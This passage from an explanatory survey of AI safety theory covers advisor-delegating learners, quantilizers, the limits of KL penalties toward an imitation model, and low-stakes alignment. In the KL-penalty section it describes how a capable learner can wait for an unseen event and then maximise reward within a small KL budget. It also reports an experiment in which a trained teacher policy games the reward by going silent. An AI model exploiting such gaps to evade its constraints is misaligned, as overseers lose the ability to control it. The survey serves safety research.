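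- The advisor never takes an action that reduces the value achievable in the long run.
- The advisor takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above ε.

If ε is 1%, the advisor can make a poor choice almost 99% of the time, as long as no choice leads into a trap.

The learner starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the world and the advisor's habits. It picks one at random, favoring likelier ones, and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers. If so, the action is safe, since a sane advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor would never take the action under even one of those hypotheses, the learner delegates to the advisor.

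The learner also drops hypotheses that have become very unlikely, because otherwise it would keep delegating because of remote possibilities. This creates a small risk that it drops the true hypothesis and then enters a trap.

Suppose the learner plans about H steps ahead. Its regret, as a share of the largest possible reward, is at most on the order of H^(−1/4), and it delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. Ignoring factors that depend on the problem, if H is 100 million, the regret is at most 1% and the learner delegates about 100 times. But those factors can be enormous. With 1,024 hypotheses, two possible actions and ε at 1%, H must be nearly 10^29 before the bound falls to 1%, even ignoring a constant. The learner may do much better than the bound, but the proof doesn't show that it does. If a trap destroys all future reward, a regret of 1% still allows about a 1% chance of falling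 into one.

The post on merely sane advisors concedes that its requirement is unrealistic for humans, because the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. This is especially demanding when something could cause a catastrophe at any moment, such as a fault that could destroy a power station. Any delay is then risky, so only an advisor who responds in the best possible way counts as sane.

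A later extension therefore separates dangerous states, where the catastrophe may happen at any step, from safe states, where someone has averted it. The advisor still has to be sane in safe states, but in dangerous ones its actions may carry a small risk at each step. In some cases, the learner then averts a catastrophe that the advisor alone would almost certainly fail to avert.

For example, suppose only one plan of 100 yes-or-no choices averts the catastrophe. The advisor can recognise the right plan but searches for it at random, which takes around 2^100 steps. If each step carries a one-in-ten-billion risk of catastrophe, the advisor has almost no chance of succeeding. The learner has a short list of candidate plans and needs the advisor only to recognise the right one. The learner's risk of catastrophe goes to zero as plans get longer, provided the risk per step also shrinks fast enough.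 But the proven bound on that risk shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4) for a plan of n choices. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is 32% for 100 choices and 10% for 10,000.

The example also brings back the need for an accurate judge. When the advisor considers a wrong plan, the chance of approving it must be at most about one in ten billion.

One critic questioned whether a sane advisor would exist. To know which actions are catastrophic, the advisor would have to understand much of the AI's reasoning, including its model of the world. Suppose the AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it delegates a decision to someone who doesn't understand reactors. Even if that person acts sensibly on their own, they may not do so after taking over a plan they can't follow.

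One proposed answer is for the advisor to keep a diary explaining each decision. Since the AI takes only actions that the advisor might take, it would have to keep the diary too. If the advisor would never build a reactor without reading an explanation, the AI would then provide one. The critic replied that this is essentially the same as requiring transparency. The advisor also has to be able to tell whether the explanation is true and complete, which is again the problem of informed oversight.

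### Limiting how far the learner departs from people

A learner doesn't need a mentor's answers if it stays close to what people already do. Jessica Taylor's version of this idea is the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that tries to maximize its stock market profits regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of behaviour, such as the drives of careful people. It ranks the drives by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No drive becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so

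expected harm ≤ (expected harm under the base distribution) / q.

This is the K × m bound on risk after training, with K fixed at 1/q and m now covering every catastrophe in the base distribution. Suppose one human drive in ten million is a catastrophe. With q at 1%, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 100,000. The risk reaches that limit if all the catastrophes are among the best-rewarded 1% of drives, which could easily happen if faster drives earn more reward.

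This bound holds even if nobody can recognise a catastrophe, as long as the people who supply the base distribution rarely cause one. *When to use quantilization* explains the assumption in terms of a teacher who writes the reward function. The assumption allows the teacher to forget to penalise some failures, but not the ones they often commit themselves. The analyst with the 6.5-metre guideline could break it by regularly speeding on 6.8-metre streets and not penalising that in the reward function.

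The factor 1/q applies when the car chooses once among whole drives. If it quantilizes each decision separately, the factors multiply. With q at 10% for each of ten decisions, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* shows that planning many decisions in this cautious way is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. It builds on a version for repeated games that assumes the harm from each round is independent of the harm from other rounds. That assumption fails if several decisions cause a catastrophe only in combination.

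### When the base is only a model of people

Developers of language models use a KL penalty to keep the learner close to a model that imitates people, which only approximates the distribution of trusted human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty may not keep a capable learner safe.

Suppose careful people never accelerate when snow covers the street signs. The imitator's training data included no such street, so it gives accelerating a probability of one in 1,000 instead of zero. If accelerating earns the most reward, a quantilizer with q at 0.1% will do it every time. The quantilizer stays within its limit relative to the imitator but does something the people would never do.

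Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people will behave as usual until a certain event first happens, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Past data can't count against this hypothesis, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the exception adds 20 bits to the program, the hypothesis keeps at least 2^−20, or about a millionth, of the weight of the same hypothesis without the exception. A learner can therefore wait for such an event and then maximise reward for any length of time, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 20 bits.

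More training data helps very little. The simplest event that has not yet happened gets more complex as more things happen, but more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral play a student. A second policy played the teacher, and it was trained by reinforcement learning to make the student's replies sound more positive while staying close to Mixtral. A fixed KL budget limited how far the teacher could diverge from Mixtral in each conversation. With a budget of 20 nats (about 29 bits), the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and many empty replies fit into one conversation. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after that Mixtral itself assigned high probability to further silence, so staying silent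 used almost no more of it.

With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher still fell silent, but less consistently. That budget roughly corresponds to behaviour with a probability of one in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers keep ignoring a student in even that share of real conversations. Another language model compared the conversations and rated the original model's higher 85% of the time at the smaller budget and 89% at the larger one.

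A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the theorem applies to an imitator that no computer can run. The experiment supports one part of the argument, that a learner can easily switch an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, but it doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple.

Cohen and colleagues propose bringing back the mentor. A *pessimistic imitator* keeps every model of human behaviour that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If one model gives accelerating a probability of 0.1% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor for help with the remaining probability. If the true model of the people being imitated is among the plausible ones, a learner that stays within a KL budget of the pessimistic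 imitator also stays within that budget of the people.

The requests for help become rarer but may never stop. The theory guarantees only that the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum. A learner that asks with probability 1/√t at step t satisfies this and still asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also knew of no practical way to compute such an imitator. Even a perfect imitator could cause any catastrophe that the people it imitates sometimes cause.

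### Accepting only low stakes

Developers don't need a safe mentor if they use AI only where no small number of decisions matters much, as Christiano argues in *Low stakes alignment*. They keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses become serious. The developers therefore don't have to find rare failures in advance, and they don't need an adversary.

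Christiano measures the loss from each decision by comparing it with the one an aligned system would have made, assuming that all later decisions are good. The total loss is the sum of these differences. With a perfect objective, standard training keeps the total to at most the order of ρk√T, where ρ is the most damage one decision can do, k is the retraining delay, and T is the number of decisions. The proof covers only simple (convex) learning problems, but Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly.

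Suppose each decision is worth one unit and can do at most one unit of damage, and retraining lags 1,000 decisions behind. Over ten billion decisions, the bound on the loss is about 100 million units, or 1% of the total value. If one decision could do a million units of damage, the bound would be 10,000 times the total value, so it would guarantee nothing.

The overseer now only has to be right on average, but systematic errors still matter. Suppose a parking robot often scratches other cars, and the analyst doesn't count scratches as damage. Retraining with the same analyst never corrects this, so the total harm grows in proportion to T, not √T. When stakes are low, each scratch does little harm, which gives someone time to notice the problem and change the labels. The developers have to be sure that no decision can do much damage and that the system can't interfere with its own retraining.

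These conditions exclude driving a car on a residential street. They also exclude surgery, rescue work and controlling a spacecraft, which Kosoy gives as examples of tasks where a mistake can be fatal and a simulation may not capture everything that matters. More generally, they exclude any setting where AI systems could quickly corrupt their training or take control of resources from people.

Low stakes for each decision don't guarantee a good outcome overall. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand the steps, the situation can get steadily worse even though no single decision does much harm. Retraining can prevent this only if the overseer can tell which steps made things worse.
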